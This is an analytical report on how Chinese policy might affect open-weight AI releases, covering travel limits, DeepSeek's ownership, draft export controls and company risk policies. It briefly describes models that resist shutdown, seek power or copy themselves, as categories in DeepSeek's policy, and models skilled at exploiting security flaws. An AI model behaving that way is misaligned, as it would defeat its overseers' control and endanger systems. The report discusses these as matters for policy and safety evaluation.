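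China has long imposed such limits on foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, but applying them to private firms is unusual. Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips, but they did not necessarily need permission. Officials now choose people by their individual importance to the country as well as by rank or employer, and have notified people including founders, researchers and executives. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the limits cover.

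By September, some senior figures in AI and semiconductors had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report summarised in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). Officials planned to add more people over time, but this was not a general travel ban, and it was unclear whether the requirement applied to every restricted person's family.

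These individual approvals are separate from a regulation that took effect on 15 September, which lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving China if they have broken the rules on importing or exporting technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The regulation does not generally require people to seek approval before a trip, according to *841 号令深度解读* by 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The approvals that Bloomberg describes must therefore have some other basis, perhaps direct instructions to the people concerned, which would make them hard for outsiders to trace. The regulation may still apply broadly. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that its security terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

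A third set of rules, on outbound investment, has applied since 1 July. It restricts companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

None of this gives officials a say in whether a company releases its weights. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its largest open model, in August 2026, about three months after the first report that its staff needed permission to travel. Engineers know how their company prepared its data, which experiments failed and what it will try next, and very little of that can be recovered from the weights. A government that mainly wants to keep the ability to build future models at home can therefore restrict engineers' travel without restricting downloads.

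The limits could still affect releases indirectly. A founder who needs an official's permission to attend a conference has a reason to comply if another official asks the company to hold back a model. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though an informal request might not leave any.

### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took its first outside investment in 2026, and state investors now own part of it. The company raised about 51 billion yuan in June and about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in a second round. The press reported the second round's details at the end of October, and the new investors appeared in the company registry in November.

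DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put around 20 billion yuan of his own money into the company's June round, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some observers had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round instead.

*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) lists the second round's 31 investors from the registry. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money, or roughly 10 billion yuan. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile and an arm of the state-backed broker Citic Securities were next, with 7.7% each. China Telecom, also state-owned, supplied 2.9%, as did the phone maker Vivo and the appliance maker Midea. The rest included carmakers, chip companies and venture capital firms.

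Reported figures imply that state investors own about 5% of DeepSeek through its two funding rounds. They provided 27% of the money raised in the second round, 2% in the first, and about 19% across both, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, and 27% of that stake is 4.7% of the company. The state's contribution to the first round, about 1 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 330 billion, adds no more than 0.3 percentage points.

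Nearly all of that 5% comes without votes. The second-round investors hold no DeepSeek shares directly. They put their money into a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns the shares, and they receive the economic benefit. A separate company runs the partnership as its general partner, and Liang owns 99% of that company. When the investors came in, the general partner's own share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, but it remained in charge, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*

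IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang still holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. That is just above the two thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires for a merger, a dissolution or a change to the articles of association. State investors could not vote to move DeepSeek into a national project, or to stop it from publishing a model, against Liang's wishes.

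One state investor, the national AI fund, kept its voting rights in DeepSeek's first round, in which it invested about 980 million yuan. The other outside investors had to invest through Liang's partnership, give up their votes and accept a five-year lock on their shares unless the company went public sooner. At the reported valuation, the fund received about 0.3% of DeepSeek, too little to decide a shareholder vote. But a tiny stake can carry special rights. In 2021, a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. No such seat for the fund appears in the accounts of DeepSeek's rounds.

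DeepSeek's plans to go public may give the state more influence over it. 郑 cites confirmation that the company has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and 刘 relays market reports that it aims to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. A listing there requires the exchange's approval and registration with the securities regulator. While the application is pending, DeepSeek will have a strong reason to avoid conflict with the government, whatever voting rights its shareholders have.

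### Who gets the chips

Under state allocation of computing power, officials rather than prices would determine which developers receive chips and data center capacity. China has parts of such a system. Local governments give companies vouchers to spend on computing, and public money has paid for several large data centers. These measures make computing cheaper for some companies but are far from rationing.

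DeepSeek, for one, still has to buy its own servers. During the four months of its second funding round, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to Zhidongxi. That was more than five times the price in most other countries, and it was one reason DeepSeek doubled the amount it set out to raise. At 19 million yuan each, the whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 5,500 servers, or 44,000 chips, leaving nothing for salaries or electricity.

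A company facing such prices would find it hard to turn down cheap state computing capacity, even with conditions attached. Officials could require their approval for the release of any model trained on the state's machines. But a ministry that wanted more open models could equally reserve public capacity for developers who promised to publish theirs. State allocation of capacity could therefore either increase or reduce openness, but it would give officials power over whether a company can train its next flagship model at all.

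### Joint projects and nationalisation

In a joint project, the companies would contribute staff and computing power to a single model. China's nearest precedent is Wu Dao, a series of models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the city and the science ministry. In 2021, a team of about 100 researchers under Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, announced a version with 1.75 trillion parameters. The team came largely from universities and did not take over any leading company's research. Today's developers train competing models and raise money separately, so it seems unlikely that they have secretly merged their main efforts, though smaller shared projects could go unnoticed.

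The leaders of a joint project would decide whether to publish the joint model. Whether companies could still publish other models would depend on how much they had handed over. Alibaba, for example, could still build and publish small versions of Qwen if it had lent some researchers and kept its data centers, but it would have little of its own to publish if it had transferred everything.

Nationalisation goes further in law, because the state would hold a controlling stake and could appoint the management. The state could then review every release, or leave the old managers in place and let them publish as before. Nationalised labs would not have to pool their work. DeepSeek and Moonshot could keep competing under state ownership, as China Mobile and China Telecom do.

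### State laboratories that publish and private companies that do not

State-owned and state-backed organisations in China already publish weights. In 2024, the state-controlled company China Telecom released TeleChat2-115B, a 115-billion-parameter model that it trained on Chinese chips. The state can evidently own a developer outright and still let it publish weights.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government backs, has published more than most. Its Intern-S1, released in July 2025, has about 241 billion parameters and is designed for scientific work such as chemistry and materials research. Intern-S1-Pro followed in February 2026 with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 22 billion at a time. The laboratory reported that this model did best on specialised scientific tasks. It did not match the leading closed models as a general-purpose model, and within six months Kimi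 K3 surpassed it in size, with nearly three times as many parameters.

Intern-S1 also shows how much a state laboratory can depend on private ones. Its language component is Alibaba's Qwen3, which the Shanghai researchers trained further on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific text. They could do this because Alibaba had published the weights. Otherwise, the laboratory would have needed a private agreement with Alibaba, another base model or a far more expensive training run.

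BAAI mostly publishes smaller and more specialised models. Its BGE models convert text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings. They are among the most widely used models of their kind, and the best-known version has fewer than 600 million parameters. Emu3.5, released in October 2025, generates both text and images and has 34 billion parameters. These models are useful research tools, but they do not compete with the flagship models of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

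These models are weaker evidence about what a state owner would do with a frontier model because their capabilities are limited. Publishing a search tool, or a scientific model less capable than the best general models, gives a foreign government or a hacker little they could not already download. The state loses almost nothing by doing so and earns goodwill among researchers. A state that releases BGE might still withhold a model that was the best in the world at finding software flaws.

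Z.ai is a harder test because its models are much closer to the frontier. State-owned funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it in 2025, and it published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But the funds are minority investors, so this shows only that a company can take state money and still publish strong models. No wholly state-owned developer has yet had to choose between publishing a world-leading model and keeping it private.

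Private ownership does not guarantee openness either. ByteDance has kept models closed, and so has Alibaba with some of its strongest. Baidu switched from closed to open models without a change of ownership.

### Where the power over releases would lie

Only a release rule directly controls publication, and it can apply to both private and state-owned developers. A joint project or nationalisation would also give the state control over releases, but the state would still have to decide against publishing. A release rule is therefore the easiest way to stop open-weight releases. Beijing could apply it to ten companies at once, limit it to the strongest models and relax it later, without buying shares or moving engineers.

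Shareholdings matter when they bring votes, a board seat or a veto, and the state's 5% of DeepSeek appears to bring almost none of these. Even if DeepSeek's partnership agreement changed to let China Mobile and the other state investors vote their shares, they would hold far less than a majority. A special right to approve releases would matter more than another 10% of the shares.

Computing power would affect releases through the conditions attached to it, or by leaving a company with no new flagship model to publish. Travel limits do not affect the decision to release a model. Both can tighten considerably while downloads continue, as happened at Alibaba in the summer of 2026.

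## How China's export rules treat the publication of model weights

China's government controls the transfer of technology abroad through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding the largest AI models to it. If they adopt the draft unchanged, a company will probably need a licence to publish the weights of such a model for the first time, and officials will grant the licence almost automatically. This would hardly slow open releases at first, but it would give officials a role in them that they do not have today.

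### Prohibited, restricted and free technology

The catalogue has two lists. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list, and they need a licence from the commerce ministry before exporting those on the restricted list. They can export other technologies freely. The lists mostly cover know-how, such as designs and production processes, rather than the goods made with it. Under the October draft, for instance, a Chinese company could sell solar panels abroad without a licence but might need one to teach a foreign manufacturer how to make them.

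Under China's regulations on technology trade, an exporter ordinarily asks for permission to negotiate with a foreign buyer, then applies for a licence once it has a contract. This procedure does not fit open-weight releases well, because a company that puts a model on a public website has no buyer and no contract.

The ministries revise the lists every few years. The July 2025 revision was the fourth since they issued the catalogue, according to the Japan External Trade Organization (2025) in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正*. The ministries added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The changes took effect on publication, under Announcement No. 28 of 2025.

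AI was in the catalogue before 2026. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added technology for recommending content to individual users. The addition meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

A separate law covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), by four lawyers at Han Kun, describes the two systems as running in parallel without fully overlapping. It adds that since 2025 regulators have examined transfers of core AI technology more closely and have looked beyond formal changes of ownership. A model outside the catalogue could therefore still be controlled under the dual-use rules.

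### From a scholar's proposal to talks with companies

In May 2026 the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a three-tier system for open models at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. Developers of basic tools would only have to register them, stronger models would need a review before release, and the most capable would stay in China. The court does not write export rules, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes the proposal as unofficial. But in June officials began closed-door talks on the same question, led by the commerce ministry and attended by the state planning agency.

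News of the talks came out in July. Reuters reported that the authorities had consulted Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and that the limits on overseas access under discussion extended to unreleased models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 21 July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. The newspaper also reported that officials might control downloads of weights while leaving API access unrestricted.

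Such a split would suit a government that wants foreign customers but worries about losing control of the technology. It would have spared ByteDance, whose main models are closed, and most affected the start-ups that publish their flagship models. But the ministry had not yet proposed any rule when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, six days after the Financial Times report.

### The draft of 16 October

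The commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 items to the catalogue, including 23 on AI, 12 on solar power and 5 on biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40 items, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list.

Three of the prohibited items matter most for AI models. One is technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it, which helps it escape detection. Another is large models trained on China's "core data", according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Core data is the highest grade in China's data security law and includes data that bear on national security and the most important parts of the economy. The third is high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure,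 defence or core government work.

According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the restricted list would include the most advanced large models and AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. It would also cover voiceprint recognition and designs for three-dimensional flash memory and AI chips with stacked components. The newspaper quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher, who summarizes the scheme as a ban on "core" large models and restrictions on "important" ones.

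Under the draft, whether a large model is banned from export would depend on its training data, not its ability, though Zhao's summary could suggest that the strongest models would be banned. A general-purpose flagship trained on websites, books and code would normally be restricted at most, however capable it was. The draft is milder than Chen's proposal, which would keep the most capable models in China. Outsiders would struggle to check how a company had classified its model because Chinese developers rarely publish their training data.

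A ministry spokesperson explained the aims to reporters the same day. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the harm would be greater if non-state groups obtained such technology. The ministry also wanted to encourage open source, and promised that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export.

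The ministries proposed several exceptions. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. They also would not cover access to a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or software that runs on the provider's servers. Some exports of restricted technology would get easier treatment, such as automatic licences. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists these exports as open-source AI technology, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip fabrication abroad, joint research using overseas resources, and work on international standards.

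The spokesperson promised further help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. This could give Beijing a little leverage, since it could make later transfers easier for members than for others.

### The thresholds

The ministry told reporters that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. For large models, the best-supported threshold is 2 trillion parameters. The Associated Press reported this figure and an alternative test of "certain world-leading capabilities" on the day of the draft, in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Caixin gives the same figure in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

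Saillofest's *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that the controls would cover a model's weights and source code. It also cites Bloomberg for a more precise version of the capability test, which is whether a model ranks among the world's top ten in tests of performance and safety. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also refers to a ranking. Saillofest adds, however, that the ministries had left the threshold to the final version. The announcement's main text contains no figure and refers readers to an annex for the technical scope. The Associated Press, Bloomberg and Caixin all give 2 trillion, so that figure is probably right for the draft. It could still change, because the ministries invited comments on the thresholds and the choice of technologies.

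The evidence for another reported threshold, 10^26 training operations, is much weaker. It rests on a social media post, and the reports by the Associated Press, Caixin and Saillofest do not mention it. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 33 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reported threshold. Qwen3.8-Max, with 95 billion parameters in use, would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about five times as many as V4-Pro had. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, would add to these totals, but a Chinese model could easily have more than 2 trillion parameters and still fall short of 10^26 operations. If only models that passed both thresholds needed a licence, the restriction might apply to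 very few.

The size threshold is simple to apply. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max are above it, and V4-Pro is below it. But a developer could stay under the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it longer.

A top-ten test would cover such a model if the model performed well enough, but the test would be harder to administer. Officials would have to choose the benchmarks and the date of the ranking. A company would also have to know its model's rank before publishing the weights, to tell whether it needed a licence. The companies tend to sell access before they publish the weights, which would help because outsiders can test a model in the interval. Rankings also change as competitors release new models, so a model that needed a licence in March might not need one in September.

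### A model of Kimi K3's size

Suppose the ministries adopt the draft unchanged and Moonshot then finishes a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot would first have to check the prohibited list. The list's two items on large models and agents would not apply if Moonshot had used no core data and had not built the model for defence or a similar purpose.

The scope of the item on malicious code is less clear. A strong general-purpose model such as K3.1 Pro can write harmful programs even if nobody designed it to. The ministries probably mean tools built for attack, since they list malicious code generation separately from large models. But if officials applied the item to any model that can write such code, they could block a flagship model's release without amending the catalogue. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data would then help the company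 legally as well.

Moonshot would next compare the model with the restricted list. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% over the limit, so its rank would not matter. Moonshot's obligations would then depend on how it supplied the model to people abroad.

| How Moonshot supplies the new model abroad | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | No licence |
| Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | A licence, possibly automatic |
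| A foreign customer's own servers | An ordinary licence |
| Free public download | Most likely an automatic licence |
| Further copies after publication | No licence |

Kimi K3 would need no licence for any of these, because its weights are already public. The relevant date is 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* gives the release date as 16 July, which is when the paid service launched.

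If Moonshot wanted to install the new model on the servers of one bank in Singapore, it would have to go through the ordinary licensing procedure, but if it published the weights for everyone, it could expect approval almost at once. It could also publish the weights first and install them at the bank afterwards, when they would count as public technology.

This makes more sense if the ministries are mainly concerned about foreign companies buying Chinese technology piece by piece. Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". A private sale gives one foreign company an advantage over Chinese competitors, while a public release gives those competitors the model too. But the arrangement is backwards as a way of limiting dangerous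 abilities, because a bank can restrict access to a model on its servers, while nobody can limit who downloads a public file.

Moonshot would also have a reason to publish more, because releasing a model's weights could spare it a separate licence application for each foreign client that wants to run the model itself. A version that Moonshot fine-tuned for a single client would not be public, however, and might need its own licence.

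Small models would be largely unaffected. The spokesperson said the controls do not cover lightweight deployment on users' own devices, even when a company uses a restricted model to provide it. Weights leave China in that case, so the ministry is not trying to keep all weights in the country. Qwen's smaller versions also have far fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

### Whether first publication counts as an export

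The exemption for public technology is ambiguous about whether it covers a model's first release. A company could argue that a model enters the public domain as soon as it is published, so publication never needs a licence. Or the exemption could apply only to models that were already public, in which case the company would need a licence to release a new one.

The wording suggests that publishing new model weights would need a licence. In Announcement No. 48 the ministries exempt technology that has "already" (已) entered the public domain. The spokesperson dealt separately with the open-sourcing of AI technology and offered it automatic licences. Exempt technology needs no licence, so the ministry must have thought that at least some open releases would fall under the controls. Caixin also treats past open models as outside the controls and future releases as eligible for automatic licences.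 China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise includes open-source releases among the exports that could get automatic licences.

According to the spokesperson, the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The answer is unclear when a developer uploads its weights only to ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, for users in China. People abroad could still download them there, or someone else could copy them to Hugging Face. If officials treated the upload as domestic, the model would become public without its developer exporting it, and the exemption would then cover it. If they treated every publicly accessible upload as an export, the licence requirement would also apply to releases meant for Chinese users. The ministry's answers did not address this case.

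Papers raise a similar problem. Already published papers are outside the controls, but the spokesperson did not name publishing a new paper among the cases that qualify for automatic licences. The list was open-ended, so new papers may still qualify. This matters because DeepSeek and Moonshot usually release a technical report with a flagship model, and a detailed report can help others train their own models.

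None of these exceptions would help a company with a model on the prohibited list, because the ministry does not issue licences for prohibited technology, including automatic ones. A company that published such a model would face penalties, and the regulation in force since September would let the authorities stop its staff from leaving the country.

### What officials could do with automatic licences

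The spokesperson said automatic licensing would "basically" let companies export as soon as they had reported the transaction. For some goods, Chinese trade law already provides for automatic licences that officials must grant to anyone who applies correctly. If the ministries applied that principle to model weights, the licence would be little more than a notification. But the word "basically" allows for exceptions, and the spokesperson did not say whether officials could refuse or delay an open release.

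A licence requirement would change the release process even if the ministry approved every application. Moonshot can now publish a model the same day it decides to. Under the draft, it would first have to classify the model, file the paperwork and wait for an answer, even if the answer came quickly. The ministry would learn of each large release in advance, so an official worried about a model could contact the developer before publication.

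The ministry could also tighten the rules quickly. It could stop the release of the largest models by removing open-source publication from the list of cases that get automatic licences, or by moving the models to the prohibited list. The July 2025 revision took effect the day it was published, so companies might have little time to prepare once the final text appeared. The draft would determine which models a veto covers and require companies to report them, which is much of the work of setting one up.

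The same procedure can loosen controls. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Two trillion parameters was an exceptional size when Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, but it may be ordinary in two years. Unless the ministries raised the threshold as models grew, the licence requirement could spread from a few flagships to most serious competitors.

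The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and the draft's generous treatment of open source suggests that the ministry took their interests into account. Some foreign outlets still asked whether the draft meant the end of large Chinese open models. Gradient Flow, writing about the earlier talks, did not expect open models to disappear, but it saw reason to stop taking every future release for granted.

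### Registration and the releases since October

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting the listed technologies. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It covers transfers of ownership to foreign parties, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, changes that put a technology under foreign control, and any other case the ministry specifies. Companies must also register exports they had started but not completed by 16 October. They decide for themselves whether a transaction falls under the rule.

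An open-weight release arguably counts as a licence to use Chinese technology abroad, since its terms allow people everywhere to use the model. But the registration form has fields for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value of the deal, which suggests that officials designed it for other kinds of transactions. Moonshot, for example, could not name in advance the people who will download a model, and the weights are free. The ministry could solve this with a separate form for open releases or a short instruction on how to fill in the existing one.

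DeepSeek and MiniMax, the first companies known to have registered, did so in October. This shows that leading developers took the interim rule seriously from the start. But registration is not approval, and it doesn't mean that either company had asked for permission to publish a model.

The first large test was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published by 5 November, while the ministries were still collecting comments. The interim rule therefore did not stop a company from publishing a model above the proposed size threshold. The release is weaker evidence about the licensing system, which was not yet in force, and it does not establish whether Moonshot had to register the release or did so.

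The comment period closed on 15 November, and no final version had been made public by early December. The previous revision took a little over six months, from the start of consultation on 2 January 2025 to publication on 15 July. At the same pace, the ministries would finish in late April 2027, though they could move faster if they considered it urgent. Until they finish, companies exporting the listed AI technologies have to register but do not need the new licences.

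## Why releases could stop without a state takeover

China's policies don't require companies to keep publishing weights. A start-up could keep its next flagship closed to earn more, or withhold it because it seemed too dangerous. Alibaba has already kept flagships closed, apparently for money, and Z.ai has delayed one over security. Officials could also forbid the release of a dangerous model without changing who owns the developer or taking control of its staff and computers.

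### What start-ups gain by publishing

Training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila. A start-up that publishes such a model lets any cloud company sell access to it, so the start-up needs something in return.

Z.ai gained fame from releasing open-weight models. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. Li Zixuan, who directs product and generative AI strategy there, said in an interview that a company can become famous by publishing a model and then earn money through its API. Cheung and Wang quote Li as saying, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li also argued that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".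 An American firm that won't send its data to servers in China may still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

Users also liked the early models partly because they were open. Meinhardt and colleagues found that people chose DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free to use, easy to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, even though other models performed better. A start-up that closed its flagship would lose most of these advantages and have to compete on quality and price.

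The chip shortage gives start-ups a more immediate reason to publish their weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. When Moonshot published the weights a week later, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away. Keeping K3 closed would not have let Moonshot make those sales itself, because it didn't have enough chips.

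These motives could weaken without any decision in Beijing. An already famous company needs less publicity. Once it has enough chips to meet demand, outside hosts take customers it could serve itself. DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026, and its investors will presumably want revenue eventually. The distrust that Li described will probably last longer, but it gives companies a reason to publish only as long as foreign customers are allowed to use the models, and some American politicians want to ban them.

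### Alibaba's changes of course

Publishing model weights costs Alibaba more than it costs a start-up. Webster points out that Alibaba has more infrastructure to serve users and wants to sell them other cloud services. A customer who runs Qwen on a rival's cloud may also buy storage and databases from that rival.

Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family, but it sold Qwen 3 Max, then its strongest model, only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported that the company's technical team and management disagreed about this. The team wanted to release the weights in full, while management prioritised API revenue. Cheung and Wang, who summarise the reports, add that the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. Management evidently prevailed for some months, because Alibaba also kept the strongest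 version of Qwen 3.6 closed.

Webster thinks business reasons most likely explain that decision. The reports of the January dispute support this, since both sides argued about revenue and openness, and Cheung and Wang don't mention any official taking part.

Alibaba then changed course with the open Qwen3.8-Max, which it launched a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3. Alibaba's reasons are not public, but competition probably played a part. A closed Qwen would have had to compete with an even larger model that customers could download for free.

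Following Moonshot, Alibaba now seeks a share of outside hosts' revenue, which would let it earn money from an open model. If a cloud company in Singapore ran Qwen3.8-Max and charged customers per token, it would keep all the income under a fully permissive licence. With a revenue share, Alibaba would receive part of that income without supplying any chips. Alibaba will have less reason to close its next flagship if enough hosts pay. But if they evade the fee or switch to models without one, the managers who argued for API revenue in January will have a stronger case.

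### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 gives the company a different reason to withhold weights. The published document, a 12-page summary of an internal framework, commits DeepSeek to open weights but sets conditions that become stricter as a model's dangerous abilities grow.

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"* (2026), DeepSeek's loss-of-control category includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or resist changes to their goals.

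In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators establish what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter because, as 刘 explained, DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that is also inclined to. If the company plans to publish a model, the evaluators repeat the tests without the filters on DeepSeek's servers.

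They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model at the time and with the leading closed models available through an API. Based on this comparison, they assign the model one of three levels for each risk area.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without server filters and committee approval |
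| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek's red-line analysis examines how close the model, with its safeguards in place, comes to a degree of danger that the company will not accept. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company draws on categories from a risk framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

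Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that at L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider publishing in stages. Refusals trained into the model are one such safeguard, though a weak one, while filters on DeepSeek's servers are not.

The ethics committee that decides on L2 and L3 models has a chairperson and two vice chairpersons, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The people who evaluate a model must work independently of those who manage its release. If DeepSeek publishes a model, it must list the risks it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons in the model card, a document that accompanies the weights.

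### A model that leads in one area only

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that trails the best open models in biology, manipulation and loss of control but breaks into computers better than any closed model. It would be rated L1 in the first three areas and L3 in cyberattacks. Because a single set of weights holds all the model's abilities, DeepSeek could not publish the harmless ones separately. The whole model would therefore face the L3 conditions, which are the strictest, even if it ranked tenth on a general leaderboard.

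DeepSeek would then have to decide how far the model was from the red line. Suppose the company had drawn that line at attacking a well-defended network without human help. If the model found flaws quickly but repeatedly failed to complete an attack, DeepSeek could record that gap as the safety margin, and the committee could approve the release.

If the model could complete the attack, DeepSeek could pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability instead of closing the model for good, ifeng reports. Moonshot did something similar when it cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Such cuts might lower DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2 without affecting its other ratings much. Meanwhile, DeepSeek could sell the uncut model through its API if it passed the separate review for online services.

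### What the policy leaves to judgement

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. The company also has not promised to publish its analyses of safety margins. DeepSeek will explain in the model card why it published a model, but if it keeps a model closed, it does not have to disclose the model's rating. The committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and the company can rewrite the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

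Because the levels are relative, other developers also influence what DeepSeek may publish. A model that was L2 in March would fall to L1 in April if Moonshot published a stronger one in between, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. A series of releases could therefore raise the overall danger in small steps that each looked acceptable. DeepSeek has some protection against this because its evaluators must record how much a release adds to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively.

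The comparison can also make the rule stricter. If other developers stopped publishing, the strongest open-weight model would stay the same while DeepSeek's models improved, so more of them would reach L2. L2 is also narrowing in at least one area. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank in 2026. As the gap closes, a model that overtakes the best open one will more often match the best closed ones too, which would put it in L3. DeepSeek could therefore keep its models closed because they had caught up with the best American ones.

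The policy was only days old in early December, and there was no sign that it had blocked a release. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August is more useful evidence of how a Chinese company behaves when its model alarms it.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

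The company argued that defenders would benefit. Its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The argument had some recent support, because Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

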